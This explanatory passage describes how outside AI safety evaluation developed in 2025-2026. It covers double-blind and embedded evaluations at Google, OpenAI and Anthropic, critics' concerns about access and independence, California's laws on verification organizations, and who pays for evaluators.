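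A new kind of test, a "double-blind" evaluation, was also ready in August. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Google ran it on Gemini. Google could not see AVERI's questions or AVERI the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and hardware checks helped confirm that both stayed hidden. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. The results were not public, and Google still controlled some of the steps that an outsider would have to trust.

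The pilot was a small-scale start on the kind of outside access that Open Philanthropy had offered to fund in 2025. It is a sign that people were working on access before the companies publicly promised it, though some of those people may have expected such a promise or hoped to bring it about.

Accenture fits the demand-first pattern better than the nonprofits do. Anthropic named it as the first embedded evaluator in September 2026, with the work led by Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture had acquired. Faculty had worked for the UK taskforce in 2023, so it was an established contractor moving into a new market. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. No philanthropic grant to an evaluator comes close to that amount, but the money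 was for AI safety in general, and an unknown share would go to evaluations.

#### Demand for what, exactly?

Even with new money, OpenAI decided what its embedded assessors could see, and critics thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

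Apollo had negotiated some protection for its independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but could not ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Apollo could not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of organizations, but thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work because its main audience was OpenAI's researchers.

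In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, including Mikita Balesni, a former member of Apollo's founding team, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni reported that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties, which would make it harder for embedded evaluators to learn what they needed.

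The science also lagged behind the demand. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests became less reliable as researchers moved from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to know whether results held outside a test's particular settings. More staff could help with both problems, but some of the methods don't exist yet. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies took little notice of their findings.

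Staffing also remained a constraint. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told CNBC that the group of organizations doing this work was not yet robust enough.

#### Writing the next set of requests

Outside organizations were still helping to create policy demand in 2026. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license "independent verification organizations" to check whether AI companies met safety criteria. It later helped draft a bill in the US Congress that included the idea. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related laws, one setting up a framework for these organizations and one creating a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the laws.

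The California case combines several of the explanations. A nonprofit developed the idea before a government requested it, companies supported it after a year of alarming incidents, and the resulting laws may give evaluators work for years. Readers of a history that began with the laws would wrongly conclude that the state had the idea first and outsiders responded.

Nobody had settled who would pay for that work. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, worried that evaluators who depended on AI companies for income would start approving everything to keep their clients. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

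Anthropic paid for Accenture's work directly because it considered the work urgent, but thought pooled or government funding would be better in the long term. Meanwhile, it was talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves. METR depends mainly on donations, so philanthropists may end up paying for outside testing that a company promised and a government encouraged.
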